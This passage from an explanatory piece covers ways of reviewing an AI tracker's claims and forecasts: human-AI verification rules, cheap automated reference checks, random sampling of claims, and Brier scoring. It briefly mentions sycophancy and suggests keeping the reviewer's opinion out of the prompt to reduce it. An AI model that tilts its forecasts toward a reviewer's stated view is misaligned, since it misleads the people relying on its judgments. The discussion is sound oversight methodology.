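With the accuracies that Jain and colleagues measured for individuals and their AI checker, this gives about 89% accuracy, slightly better than the AI alone, and requires an average of 1.3 people per claim. On six real sets of decisions, including ForecastBench questions, the rule beat a majority vote of three people with 28 to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the second person never sees the case. And in five of the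 six sets, people agreed with each other more than with the AI, so the second person was more likely to repeat the first one's mistake and overrule a correct AI.

Of the ways to review text, checking sources has the best evidence behind it, because it can correct a mistaken belief that the reviewer shares. It can also be cheap when a program does the searching. Russinovich and colleagues spent about $0.04 per paper checking references in a scan of a whole conference. Tay, of Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found almost none invented, because those tools verify each one with ordinary code. Real papers may still be cited for claims they don't support, and finding those errors usually requires reading the paper.

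Keeping the reviewer's opinion out of the prompt should reduce sycophancy. The tracker misses less useful information if the reviewer can still give it facts, such as the date of a new release, without saying what forecast they expect.

Checking a random sample of claims helps because reviewers who check only what looks suspicious will mainly find obvious errors. In İlter's audit, the program's list of 49 suspected fabrications included only five of the 13 real ones. Reviewers can also use a random sample to estimate how many errors remain, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a careful check of 30 random claims finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. The sample should include claims that the tracker is confident about, since these contained most of the remaining mistakes in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

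Scoring is the strongest check on forecasts, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the tracker or the reviewer believed, but it is also the slowest. If a reviewer kept lowering forecasts from 40% to 25% when 40% was correct, it would typically take about 160 independent questions to distinguish the damage to the Brier score from chance. Even then, the harm can be detected only if someone has recorded the tracker's original forecasts along with the reviewed ones.
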